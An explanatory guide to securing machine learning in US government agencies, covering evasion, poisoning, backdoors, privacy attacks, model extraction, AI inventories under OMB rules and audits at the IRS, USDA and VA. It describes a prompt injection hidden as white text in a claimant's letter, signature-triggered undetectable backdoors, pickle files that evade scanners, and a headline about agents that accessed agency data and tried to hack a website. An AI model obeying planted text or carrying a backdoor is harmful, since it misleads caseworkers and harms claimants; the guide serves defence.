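# Securing machine learning systems in government agencies

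## Why ordinary IT security is not enough

Machine learning security is the part of computer security that deals with software that learns its behaviour from data. Government agencies use such software to score tax returns and benefit claims, match faces, answer questions from the public and help staff draft documents. It runs on servers and networks, so attackers can break into it like any other software. It also has weaknesses that a payroll program lacks. Attackers can tamper with the data it learns from, send it inputs that produce a wrong answer, or study its answers to work out whose records it was trained on. Officials who secure these systems, or judge whether a contractor has secured them, must deal with both break-ins and these other weaknesses.

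*Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models Deployed in the Government*, a 2020 paper by Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues at the consultancy Accenture, set out the threats to public bodies at a time when, it reported, few government services ran on machine learning. In 2026 the US government opened America.gov, a portal that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer plain-language questions about federal services. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, transactions such as passport renewal and Medicare enrolment should follow before the end of the year.

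That headline reflects a change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves earlier regulations and contracts unchanged. In October the State Department extended the wording to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The text below keeps the older terms because the statutes, technical standards and research literature still use them.

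### A fraud score and the protections it already has

Suppose a benefits agency receives more claims than its investigators can check. It gathers several years of old claims, each with a record of whether an investigator found fraud, and fits a predictive model to them, meaning a model that outputs a score, a class or a forecast. For each new claim, the model multiplies facts from the form, such as declared income, the age of the bank account and the number of other claims at the address, by a set of weights and adds the results into a total z. It converts z into a fraud score between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Claims that score above 0.8 go to an investigator, and the agency holds the payment in the meantime. A training program set the weights by adjusting them until the scores fitted the old cases as closely as possible. Many real scores are calculated in more complicated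 ways, but the weaknesses are easier to see in a simple example.

The machine learning system includes the data, the model, the interface and the people who use it. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues divide those people into participants, who supply the training data; a service provider, who holds the model and runs the interface; a developer, who trains the model; and users, who send inputs and receive answers. The developer is typically the same body as the provider, but can be an outside contractor. At the benefits agency, the claimants whose honesty the agency wants to check write the model's inputs when they fill in the claim form. They are also participants, because their claims later become training examples.

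Conventional cybersecurity, the protections any IT system needs, already does much to protect this score. Patching closes known holes in the servers, access control limits which clerks can open a claim, encryption makes a stolen disk unreadable, and logs show who changed what. In US federal agencies, a senior official must also grant an authorization to operate (ATO) before anyone uses the system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *security authorization to operate* defines this as the official decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the country. The decision is based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls.

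An ATO is only as informative as that set of controls. An official can check the patching, passwords, encryption and logging on the fraud score's servers and sign in good conscience without learning whether a claimant can manipulate the score. NIST is trying to close this gap with control overlays, which are selections of standard controls tailored to one kind of system. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues similarly argued that a product can conform to a compliance standard such as FedRAMP, the US scheme for vetting cloud services, and still be open to attack by its own users.

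### Attacks that use the front door

Even an agency that does all the conventional security work well can still be attacked through its machine learning systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's taxonomy of these attacks, compiled to give later standards a shared vocabulary. Five kinds of attack matter most to an agency.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. For example, a fraud model might add 0.9 to a claim's total if the bank account is new. A fraudulent claim with a total of 1.9 would score 0.87 and go to an investigator. If the fraud ring opened the account a few months earlier, the total would fall to 1.0 and the score to 0.73, and the agency would pay. People have long lied on benefit forms, but evasion also involves choosing each detail for its effect on the score. Access control correctly lets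 the claim through, because it comes from a logged-in claimant over an encrypted connection, through a form that the agency wants people to use.

Physical objects can also fool a model. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues describe an agency that watches a restricted area with a camera and a model that detects people, and they cite an experiment in which such a model failed to detect a person carrying a particular picture. In a 2022 Nextgov interview, *New Research Points to Hidden Vulnerabilities Within Machine Learning Systems*, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, described a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier mistook for a gun.

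The agency cannot patch the fraud score as it would ordinary software, where a flaw usually sits in an identifiable piece of code that a programmer can correct without changing the rest. The code that multiplies and adds is correct, and the error lies in how the weights together score claims that the old cases never covered. The agency can retrain the model, or shift weight from the bank account to the address, but then honest people in shared housing start to score higher and the ring looks for another detail that is easy to change. Retraining on known manipulations does help, and Sehatbakhsh and colleagues recommend it. It makes the model more resistant to the manipulations that the trainers thought of, but it gives less assurance than correcting a flaw in code.

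Poisoning means tampering with training or reference data so that the system learns or repeats what the attacker wants. An attacker could break into the database and relabel fraudulent claims as honest, but good access control makes that hard. A patient attacker can poison the data without breaking in. If the agency retrains its model every year and counts any claim it paid without dispute as honest, a fraud ring can file a few hundred small, unremarkable claims that share some odd feature. The next version of the model learns to associate that feature with honesty, and the ring then files large claims that have it. The ring needs no access to the database beyond the claim form. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues set poisoning aside because they assume that users cannot alter a model once it has been trained. When an agency retrains its model on incoming cases, that assumption holds only until the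 next retraining.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the developer's subcontractor could train the fraud score to return 0.1 whenever a claim combines a certain employer code with a certain rent to the penny. The model would still do well on every test the agency runs, because no test claim would contain the trigger. Encryption and file checks would not reveal the backdoor, since they confirm only that the agency received exactly the file the supplier sent. Anley also warned that attackers can put ordinary malicious code inside a model file, for instance to install ransomware. Scanning has some chance of finding such code, but a learned trigger is harder to find because it consists of numbers that look like all the others in the model.

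In a privacy attack, someone uses a model's outputs to learn about the data it was trained on. Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in the training set, and model inversion tries to recover details of a record. Both exploit models that fit their training examples too closely and so respond differently to records they were trained on. For the benefits agency, revealing membership alone could do harm. If the training set consists of investigated claims, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in it also learns that the agency once investigated that neighbour. Encrypting the stored records does not help, because the attacker never opens them and only reads the answers the model gives in normal use.

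Sehatbakhsh and colleagues put model extraction, the theft of the model itself, under the same heading. Rearranging the formula for the simple fraud score gives z = ln(s/(1 − s)), so each exact score yields one linear equation in the unknown weights. With twenty facts on the form, there are twenty weights and one constant to find, so twenty-one suitably varied queries are enough. The thief can then test manipulated claims on a private copy, with no risk of an investigation, before sending one to the agency. The 2020 paper describes a less mathematical version, in which a broker for government-backed loans repeatedly queries a risk model until he knows the threshold below which no loan goes to a collection agency, and prices his offers accordingly.

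The danger of an attacker probing a model depends on how much of its output they can see. A claimant who learns only whether a claim was paid gets one bit of information per claim, weeks late, and risks prosecution with each attempt. A contractor or broker whose screen shows the score to three decimal places can probe the model far more easily. How much of the score to show is an interface design choice, and a routine review of access rights could easily miss the problem because the contractor is authorized to use the system.

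The last kind, prompt injection, arrived with language models. It is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Suppose caseworkers use an assistant, a system built on a large language model that answers questions or drafts text, to summarise the letters that claimants upload. One letter contains a sentence in white type on a white page, telling the model to report that a caseworker has already verified the claimant's income. The model receives the operator's instructions and the letter as one stream of text, and nothing in its design reliably prevents it from treating the letter as an instruction. A virus scanner would not detect the attack, because the letter contains no virus. If the system is an agent, which can also act through tools such as email or the case database, the sentence could ask for an action instead of a false summary. Neither the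 2020 paper nor Anley's 2022 advice mentions prompt injection, and both predate the widespread use of such assistants in offices.

### What is particular to government

Banks and insurers also use fraud scores that people try to fool, but some of the agency's difficulties are unique to it or much more severe.

Government agencies hold records that people had no real choice about providing. A shopper who distrusts a company's data practices can shop elsewhere, but a taxpayer has to file and a claimant who needs the money has to fill in the whole form. A privacy attack on an agency therefore exposes people who never accepted the risk. Even models that seem harmless can leak private information. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a statistics agency that publishes a model predicting where housing will grow. In a large city, its predictions reveal little about anyone,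 but in a small town an estate agent could combine them with other records to identify individual houses.

The outputs also carry legal force. A high fraud score can stop a family's rent assistance and start an investigation that ends in court. An attacker can poison a model to lower his own score, but also to raise the scores of honest people, such as one landlord's tenants, so that they are investigated. Those people cannot take their claim to another benefits agency. A shop with a faulty fraud filter can turn away doubtful customers for a week and absorb the lost sales, but the agency owes a decision to everyone who qualifies, so even switching the model off slows payments.

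Agencies also face several kinds of adversary. Every applicant has something to gain from a favourable score, and although most are honest, the few who are not have many chances to try to manipulate it. Foreign governments have the patience to corrupt a supplier and an interest in the records themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in its technology assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that state and non-state actors attack government and private-sector systems thousands of times a day. This shows that capable attackers are active, but the figure covers systems of every kind and does not show how often they target machine learning models. Adversaries also vary by level of government, so a county housing office faces different ones from a national tax authority.

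Sehatbakhsh and colleagues observe that duties of disclosure make all of this harder. When an agency stops a payment, the claimant can often demand reasons, and a truthful answer (your bank account is new, and three other claims share your address) also shows the next claimant how to evade detection. Secrecy deprives honest people of the means to contest a mistake, and it protects less than it appears to, because anyone with enough access to the model's answers can reconstruct much of what the agency is hiding. An agency seems better off assuming that determined opponents will learn roughly how the score works, and asking whether it will still be effective once they have.

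### The case for doing the basics first

Much of the current alarm about AI and cybersecurity concerns attacks that use AI against ordinary systems, which are a separate subject from attacks on an agency's own models. GAO's technology assessment covers AI-enabled attacks, how defenders use AI to protect their systems, and the difficulties they face in doing so. It describes a June 2026 case in which attackers used several AI agents to work on malware and test it against security products to find ways past detection. In September, a headline in the trade outlet Nextgov said that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website. Even an agency with no machine learning of its own needs defences against such attacks. GAO's summary approaches attacks on models mostly through a warning that generative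 AI can expand the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to get in.

But one of GAO's examples supports a serious objection to spending much on defending against the attacks in the previous pages. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. AI gave the campaign its scale, but he got into the devices through stolen credentials, weak passwords and a lack of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity beyond the password), all long-standing weaknesses. According to another Nextgov headline, from October, the FBI removed an Accenture contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach. If this is how attackers get in, an agency with a small security team might reasonably ask why it should spend time on poisoned training data while patches are still waiting to be installed.

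Many agencies have yet to put ordinary security measures fully in place. On 18 November 2026, GAO published an audit of zero trust, an approach in which a network verifies every user and device each time, even those already inside it. Nearly all of the 22 civilian agencies audited had a plan for zero trust. By August, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity*, only five of the plans addressed all the federal guidance that the auditors had selected. Officials at the other agencies cited shortages of staff and money, among other reasons. FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* reports that nine of the 22 had not fully documented their zero-trust progress on their most valuable and highest-impact systems, and three of those nine had not documented it at all.

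Other audits from the same year show similar gaps. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) covers eight cloud systems at four agencies, of which three had all the key security practices fully in place. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* (2026) reports that four of 21 agencies with data centres fully met the information and physical security requirements that applied to them.

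These audits measure plans, policies and controls, so the gaps they find do not mean that agencies were breached. The day after the zero trust report, Greg Bird of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks, gave a more positive account. He said 90 per cent of large agencies had begun to adopt zero trust (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*, 2026). But he also wanted agencies to stop documenting that controls exist and start testing whether they work, so even on his account the basic work is unfinished.

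The objection is right in many respects. An intruder with a stolen password can copy the benefits agency's model, read its training records and change the labels directly, without any clever queries. Protecting the model while leaving the database open would waste money. Anley's advice in Nextgov has the same priorities. He begins with nine measures for any organisation, nearly all of them conventional, such as patching, authentication, access control, audits, a vault for credentials and outside reviews. One of the nine is to run NCC Group's own auditing tool, and outside review is a service that consultancies sell, but few security people would dispute the list. He then lists six measures for machine learning. Three apply familiar controls to new objects: supply-chain checks for models from outside, safeguards against malicious changes to training data, and authentication, rate limits and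 audits for access to every model. The other three, which have less precedent, are to redesign the application so that it does not need sensitive training data, to apply privacy techniques where it does, and to consider training methods that make a model harder to fool.

Contrary to the objection, the basics are not sufficient. The Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, is one of the five agencies that satisfied GAO on every point. Zero trust at such an agency establishes that a claim comes from the person who logged in, but it cannot establish that the person did not shape the claim to get a favorable score. Neither can any other measure in Anley's first list, so an agency could complete all nine without making evasion by a verified claimant any harder.

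The record of known breaches is also a poor guide to how often attacks on models happen. A stolen password leaves traces that somebody eventually investigates, such as a login from an odd place or a ransom note, whereas a successful evasion leaves an approved claim that looks like thousands of others. If the benefits agency has never recorded an attack on its fraud score, there may have been none, or nobody may have known what one would look like. This doesn't show that attacks are common, and neither Anley's interview nor the GAO summaries count attacks on agencies' models. But the rarity of reported cases is weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for burglary or ransomware.

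It seems defensible to let the order of work depend on the system. Patching can come before protecting a model that only staff can reach and that uses records outsiders cannot influence. The fraud score cannot wait, because strangers with money at stake write its inputs every day, and several of the protections it needs (hiding the decimal places, limiting queries, checking what goes into retraining) cost little compared with a zero trust programme. To sort systems this way, an agency has to know which ones it has and who can reach them. Bird told agencies to begin there, before any particular control. In late November 2026, the open items in GAO's *Information Security* still included a recommendation that the Department of Agriculture fully identify the actors within its own IT environment.

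## Finding the agency's systems and ranking them by risk

Bird's advice to begin with a list of systems matches a duty that most federal agencies already have. A 2022 statute requires them to inventory their uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for agencies on the president's behalf, gives the current instructions in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that officials usually call M-25-21. Agencies must update the inventory at least once a year and post a public version, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

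The inventory lists each purpose for which the agency uses AI, called a use case, so one product can appear several times. OMB excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, but it counts even the simplest models, so the fraud score with its twenty weights belongs on the list. The memorandum also repeats a statutory definition of an AI system that leaves out common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. A list compiled for security purposes should include these products anyway, because an assistant inside a word processor can read the document a caseworker has open, and a claimant may have written that document.

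### What to record

A security inventory needs six facts about each system. Here they are for the benefits agency's fraud score.

| What to record | Entry for the fraud score | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of claims integrity, by name, and a deputy | Somebody must have the authority to switch it off |
| Supplier | The contractor that trained the model and the company that hosts it | Both are in a position to alter it |
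| Data | Several years of old claims, with new ones added each year | An attacker could poison these records or extract them |
| Who can supply inputs | Every claimant, and clerks who correct forms | These people can attempt evasion |
| What the output decides | Whether to hold a payment and investigate | This sets the harm from a wrong answer |
| What the system can change | The hold on a payment, and nothing else | This limits what an attacker who controls it can do |

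Ordinary asset registers usually cover the first three, but the fourth is easy to get wrong. For an assistant that summarises a caseworker's email, the correct entry is anyone who knows the caseworker's address, since their emails become input to the model. An agency might mistakenly enter only "staff" because staff type the questions.

In a list of an agency's systems, the owner's name goes out of date fastest. The chief technology officer's AI team at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had lost half its staff by May 2025, and he paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 use cases, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*. The list also needs an owner. IRS policy gives that job to a senior data official, who must also set up independent reviews of every high-impact use.

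### Tools that nobody reported

Most agencies compile the inventory by asking around, which does not guarantee that the listed systems have security approval. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General, an independent auditor inside the department, reports such gaps in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). Between July 2025 and March 2026, it examined all 82 operational use cases in the department's 2024 inventory, the latest available for most of that time. It found that 73 had gone into operation without an authorization to operate (ATO), the formal acceptance of security risk, and were missing from the department's system for tracking ATOs. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in that system.

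A missing ATO does not show that a system was insecure. The figure of 82 is less reliable than the figure of 73, because the department compiles its inventory by asking the owners of each use case to report their own tools once a year. The inspectors could not verify that the list was complete. They warned that self-reporting leaves room for shadow AI, their term for tools that employees use without the IT department's approval or oversight. The 73 are all tools that somebody reported, and the unreported ones are probably no better documented.

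The IRS has the same difficulty. GAO found that the agency's inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said they used to help build criminal tax cases. More than a quarter of the entries lacked a description of the expected benefits, which makes it hard to judge whether a risky tool is worth keeping. The total number of tools is also uncertain. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of active use cases at 126 in June 2025. The Treasury's next public inventory listed 61 for the IRS, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov, citing a report by the tax inspector general, gives an inventory of 225 as of December 2025. Different dates and inclusion rules may explain much of the gap, but an official could not be sure that any of these counts covers everything that needs protecting.

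Purchase records are a good place to look for systems that people have not reported. FedScoop reported that roughly 80 per cent of the IRS's use cases in June 2025 involved contracting, so a search of contracts, licence renewals and purchase-card statements should turn up most of them. Card statements matter because a small monthly subscription may never pass through a contracting office. USDA promised its inspectors a checklist for every IT purchase. The checklist must confirm that the tool is in the inventory before the chief AI officer approves it. Such a check should catch new purchases if an agency has enough staff to run it, but the IRS procurement office lost more than 40 per cent of its staff between May and June 2025.

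A purchasing checklist cannot catch AI that vendors add to software the agency already owns. USDA, in its compliance plan for 2025 and 2026, complained about how quickly vendors were adding generative AI to their products, and planned to identify which of its authorised systems contained any. Even a small change to an existing tool can matter. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers two chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. At the time of the review, neither tool could search the web. The VA's health service has since reported that web search is enabled in one of them, Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The tool previously worked from what staff typed or pasted in, but now anyone who can publish a web page might supply some of its input.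 The VA did not have to buy a new product to get this feature.

An agency can keep its inventory current by having someone read the vendor's release notes, compare the administrator's settings with the inventory entry, and keep new AI features off until the entry is up to date. Under M-25-21, a change of function or context that makes earlier evaluations misleading counts as a significant modification. The memo also requires the impact assessment for a high-impact use to set out how the agency will reassess the system after such a modification.

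Free web tools leave no purchase record, but an agency can look for them by comparing the addresses in its web gateway logs with a list of known AI services. This shows which offices connect to the services and roughly how much they upload. The logs usually won't show what the staff sent, and they miss personal phones. They are also poor at detecting an AI feature in an approved office suite, because its traffic may go to the same addresses as the rest of the suite. When the logs show that an office is using an AI tool, it seems wiser to ask what the office needed it for than to start with discipline, since people who expect punishment will move to their phones.

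Finally, staff tell each other what they use. Two VA employees had built an application where colleagues could share prompts, the instructions they give to a chat tool. Inspectors learned more from it about clinical use of chat tools than they could have from the VA's leaders, because the department had no way to measure that use.

### OMB's test for high-impact use

Once an agency has its list, OMB requires it to identify the high-impact uses. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to benefits, housing or credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and sensitive government information. A use that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

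OMB also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for the agency's decision. These include detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients, producing risk assessments of individuals for law enforcement, and picking faces out of a crowd in public. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official.

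Much depends on the phrase "principal basis", for which OMB sets no numerical test. A fraud score that automatically holds a payment seems to qualify, but a score that an investigator reads alongside ten other facts might not. An agency that wants to avoid paperwork therefore has a reason to describe its scores as one factor among many.

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

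- test it before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results;
- complete an impact assessment covering purpose, data quality, effects on privacy and rights, and costs, with an independent review and a signature from the person accepting the risk;
- monitor its performance and security, and look for harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
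- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply, with two exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver annually, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. OMB treats the acceptance of AI risk as separate from the ATO, so a high-impact system needs both.

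OMB issued M-25-21 only about a year after the memo it replaced, so an official should check for a newer version before planning around the dates in M-25-21. The tax inspector general was still judging the IRS against M-25-21 in September 2026.

### What happened when the IRS and the VA applied it

The IRS had correctly labelled the five uses that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined. All five were in operation and helped the agency select its workload using data from a central warehouse. ExecutiveGov reports that two had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. Four of the five had no records of data-quality testing. Staff told the auditors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use. That may well be true, but without records nobody can repeat the checks or see what they missed. The warehouse's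 web page carried a warning not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

Five uses out of 225 are too few to give a failure rate for the whole agency, and the audit checked for documents, so it does not establish that any taxpayer was wrongly selected. The timing is more troubling, because OMB's deadline passed in April 2026, after which any high-impact use without an impact assessment or a waiver should have stopped. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that the IRS instead committed to completing assessments for "currently deployed" high-impact uses as of November. That suggests the uses kept running, and that the duty to stop is weaker in practice than on paper. In the agency's defence, its research division said it had received no implementation guidance from the Treasury as of July, and the IRS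 told the auditors that it had introduced standard data-quality procedures that month.

At the VA, the problem arose earlier, in the rating itself. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the department gave staff two general-purpose chat tools approved for use with patient information, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, and rated neither as high-impact. Inspectors interviewed leaders and reviewed documents between October 2025 and February 2026. They also read the 135 prompts in the sharing application and classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes. They considered the risk to patients serious enough to issue an early warning in January.

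VA leaders had reasons for moving quickly. They likened the tools to search engines and held users responsible for using the answers well. They thought some safeguards were impractical, and one told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". OMB had told agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation. Another possible reason is that clinicians who can't get an approved tool may paste patients' notes into an unapproved one.

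The VA Office of Inspector General replied that these tools, unlike a search engine that finds links, compose new text, such as a draft entry for a patient's medical record. The same OMB memorandum calls for safeguards in proportion to the expected risk. The VA had already rated Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes, as high-impact, and most of the clinical prompts given to the chat tools were for similar work. The inspectors cited Elham Asgari and colleagues, who in 2025 measured a hallucination (fabrication) rate of 1.5 per cent in AI-written clinical notes and judged 44 per cent of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

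I think the comparison with the scribe is enough to make the inspectors' argument the stronger one, although their evidence has limits. Staff chose which prompts to share, so 79 out of 135 can't be taken as the clinical share of all use. The inspectors also found no patient who had been harmed. They searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI, but the system had no category for it, and the VA couldn't identify which records a chat tool had helped to write.

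The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They judged that this use was not high-impact, because the tool's output was not the principal basis for their decisions. This seems right, and the VA should likewise have rated what people did with the tool instead of rating the product. The head of the health service accepted two of the three recommendations outright and the other in principle. The target date for all three is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline.

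### Ranking three systems

The high-impact label identifies the systems where a wrong answer would matter most, but it does not measure how easily an attacker could reach them. The illustrative scores below rate three systems from 1 (low) to 3 (high): the fraud score, a staff assistant that can read and send email from a caseworker's mailbox, and a model that finds potholes in photographs taken from maintenance trucks. Harm is the damage an attacker could do by controlling the system, exposure is how easily hostile people can supply its inputs, and irreversibility is how hard the damage is to undo.

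| System | Harm | Exposure | Irreversibility | Product | High-impact under M-25-21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Presumed |
| Staff assistant with mailbox access | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 | Probably not |
| Pothole detector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Probably not |

The fraud score gets the highest mark for harm because it affects payments across a whole programme. Claimants supply its inputs, but probing it is slow and risky for them. The agency can release a payment it wrongly held, though perhaps too late for the claimant to pay the rent, and it may never recover money it paid to a fraud ring. The assistant puts fewer people at risk because each mailbox holds only one caseworker's correspondence. But anyone can email it for free, as often as they like, and nobody can take back a confidential letter once the assistant has sent it to a stranger. Someone could paint a false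 pothole on a road, but they would gain little, and the repair crew would see that no repair was needed.

An agency that worked only from the high-impact list would secure the fraud score but might never test the assistant. By contrast, a model that uses sealed sensors to predict when a dam gate will fail could easily be high-impact, yet few outsiders can tamper with its inputs. According to FedScoop, the IRS is preparing an agent to route scanned mail from taxpayers. Routing a letter decides little about the sender, but anyone who can mail one can give the model text to read.

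OMB's memorandum lists adversarial evasion among the sources of risk, and the monitoring it requires covers security. But its definition of risks from AI excludes the privacy, security and confidentiality of training data and inputs, which agencies must manage under other policies. Agencies would normally examine these issues when granting an authorization to operate (ATO), but most of USDA's use cases had no ATO.

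The products in the table are only a rough guide, because a 2 is not exactly twice as bad as a 1, so it helps to change the scores and see whether the ranking changes. If the agency stops the assistant from sending email, so that it can only mislead a caseworker who still has the original letter, its irreversibility falls to 1 and its product to 6, below the fraud score's. If a contractor's screen shows fraud scores to three decimal places, that system's exposure rises to 3 and its product to 18, the same as the assistant's original product. The order of the top two therefore depends on design choices that the agency can make this month. The pothole detector can wait, because it stays last whichever single score changes.

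## Buying a system and checking the model inside it

How an agency buys a system determines whether it can make such design changes itself or has to negotiate them. If the fraud score runs on the agency's own servers, its staff can hide the decimal places. If a vendor runs it, the staff have to ask the vendor, which must agree only if the contract requires it.

### Who holds the model

A hosted model runs on machines that a vendor controls, and the agency sends it inputs over the network and gets answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (the numbers that training produced), and the agency downloads them and runs the model on its own servers. An agency can also build a model in-house, as the benefits agency could with its old claims.

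| Duty | Hosted by a vendor | Open-weight, on agency servers | Built in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and guard the servers | Vendor | Agency | Agency |
| Check model files before loading them | Vendor | Agency | Agency, for parts from outside |
| Know what the model learned from | Vendor, which may not tell | Developer, which may not tell | Agency |
| Decide when the model changes | Vendor, within the contract | Agency | Agency |
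| Decide who can send inputs and see outputs | Agency, within the vendor's settings | Agency | Agency |
| Test the system on the agency's own cases | Agency | Agency | Agency |

Most agencies have few specialists, so hosting suits them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from. Most of the contracts were for services. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems told the auditors that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the algorithm did. The drawbacks of hosting are that the agency's data goes off its premises and the vendor can change the model.

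Federal agencies rely on FedRAMP, the vetting program for cloud services, to check a host's conventional security. Each authorization covers a particular service, so a model offered through an authorized cloud may not be covered when an agency buys it directly from its maker. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were offering their models to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for their own accreditation, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

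An agency that runs an open-weight model keeps its data in-house, and the model stays the same until the agency replaces it. Staff can also examine the model's parameters, which a host would rarely allow. But the agency has to supply the hardware and install patches itself, and it may have nobody to call when something goes wrong.

An agency knows its system best when it builds the system in-house. That is realistic for a fraud score with twenty weights, but almost no agency can realistically build a large language model. Even a small in-house model usually depends on outside software libraries, and the agency needs a team that can build it. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, the four above and the Department of Commerce, said that access to data scientists, software engineers and similar experts was a problem.

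It seems reasonable for many agencies to own the fraud-scoring model, which is small and is trained on sensitive records, and to rent the assistant. An agency without a data scientist may be safer renting both.

### Model files that run code

A model arrives as a file of numbers, but some file formats can also hold instructions. Pickle, a format built into Python, was long the usual way to save models made with the popular PyTorch toolkit. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and these instructions can call functions on the machine that loads it. A malicious file can therefore rebuild a working model and also send the server's passwords to an attacker. This happens as soon as an analyst loads the file, before anyone uses the model.

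Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. Since early 2025, PyTorch has also blocked most pickle instructions by default when loading a model. Neither measure helps if the model comes with its own Python scripts and an analyst turns on the setting that lets them run.

Attackers can evade scanners that search pickle files for calls to dangerous functions. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way and damaged them partway through. The damage interfered with the scan, but Python still ran the malicious instructions that came before the damaged part.

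An agency also needs to know that it has the file the developer published. It can check by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the hash the developer published. Altering a single weight produces a different hash. But an intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published hash. A digital signature is stronger evidence, because only someone with the developer's private key can make a valid one.

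For an open-weight model, staff can check the signature and then scan the file. If the file is in pickle format, they can convert it to safetensors on a machine with no network connection and nothing worth stealing, since converting the file means loading it. They then record the hash of the converted file and set the production servers to load only that file. For a hosted model, the vendor should be doing all this, and the agency can ask it to describe how.

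### Backdoors that inspection can miss

A model can pass all of these checks and still have a backdoor, and testing is unlikely to find the trigger by luck. In the earlier example, the trigger was a certain employer code combined with a certain rent. With 10,000 possible codes and 100,000 possible rents (every cent up to $1,000), there are a billion combinations. If all are equally likely, a test with a million random claims has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including the trigger.

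Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical search for backdoors can always succeed, though a cleverer search might do better. They consider a buyer who pays an outside trainer for a classifier.

One result concerns a buyer who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The trainer takes an honest model and adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the fine detail of the input, such as tiny differences in the brightness of a photograph. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest version, so the buyer would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as everyday internet security does, and shows that no test that finishes in a reasonable time has more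 than a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the two models differ. The input needs enough room for a signature, so a photograph or a long document would work, but a short form might not.

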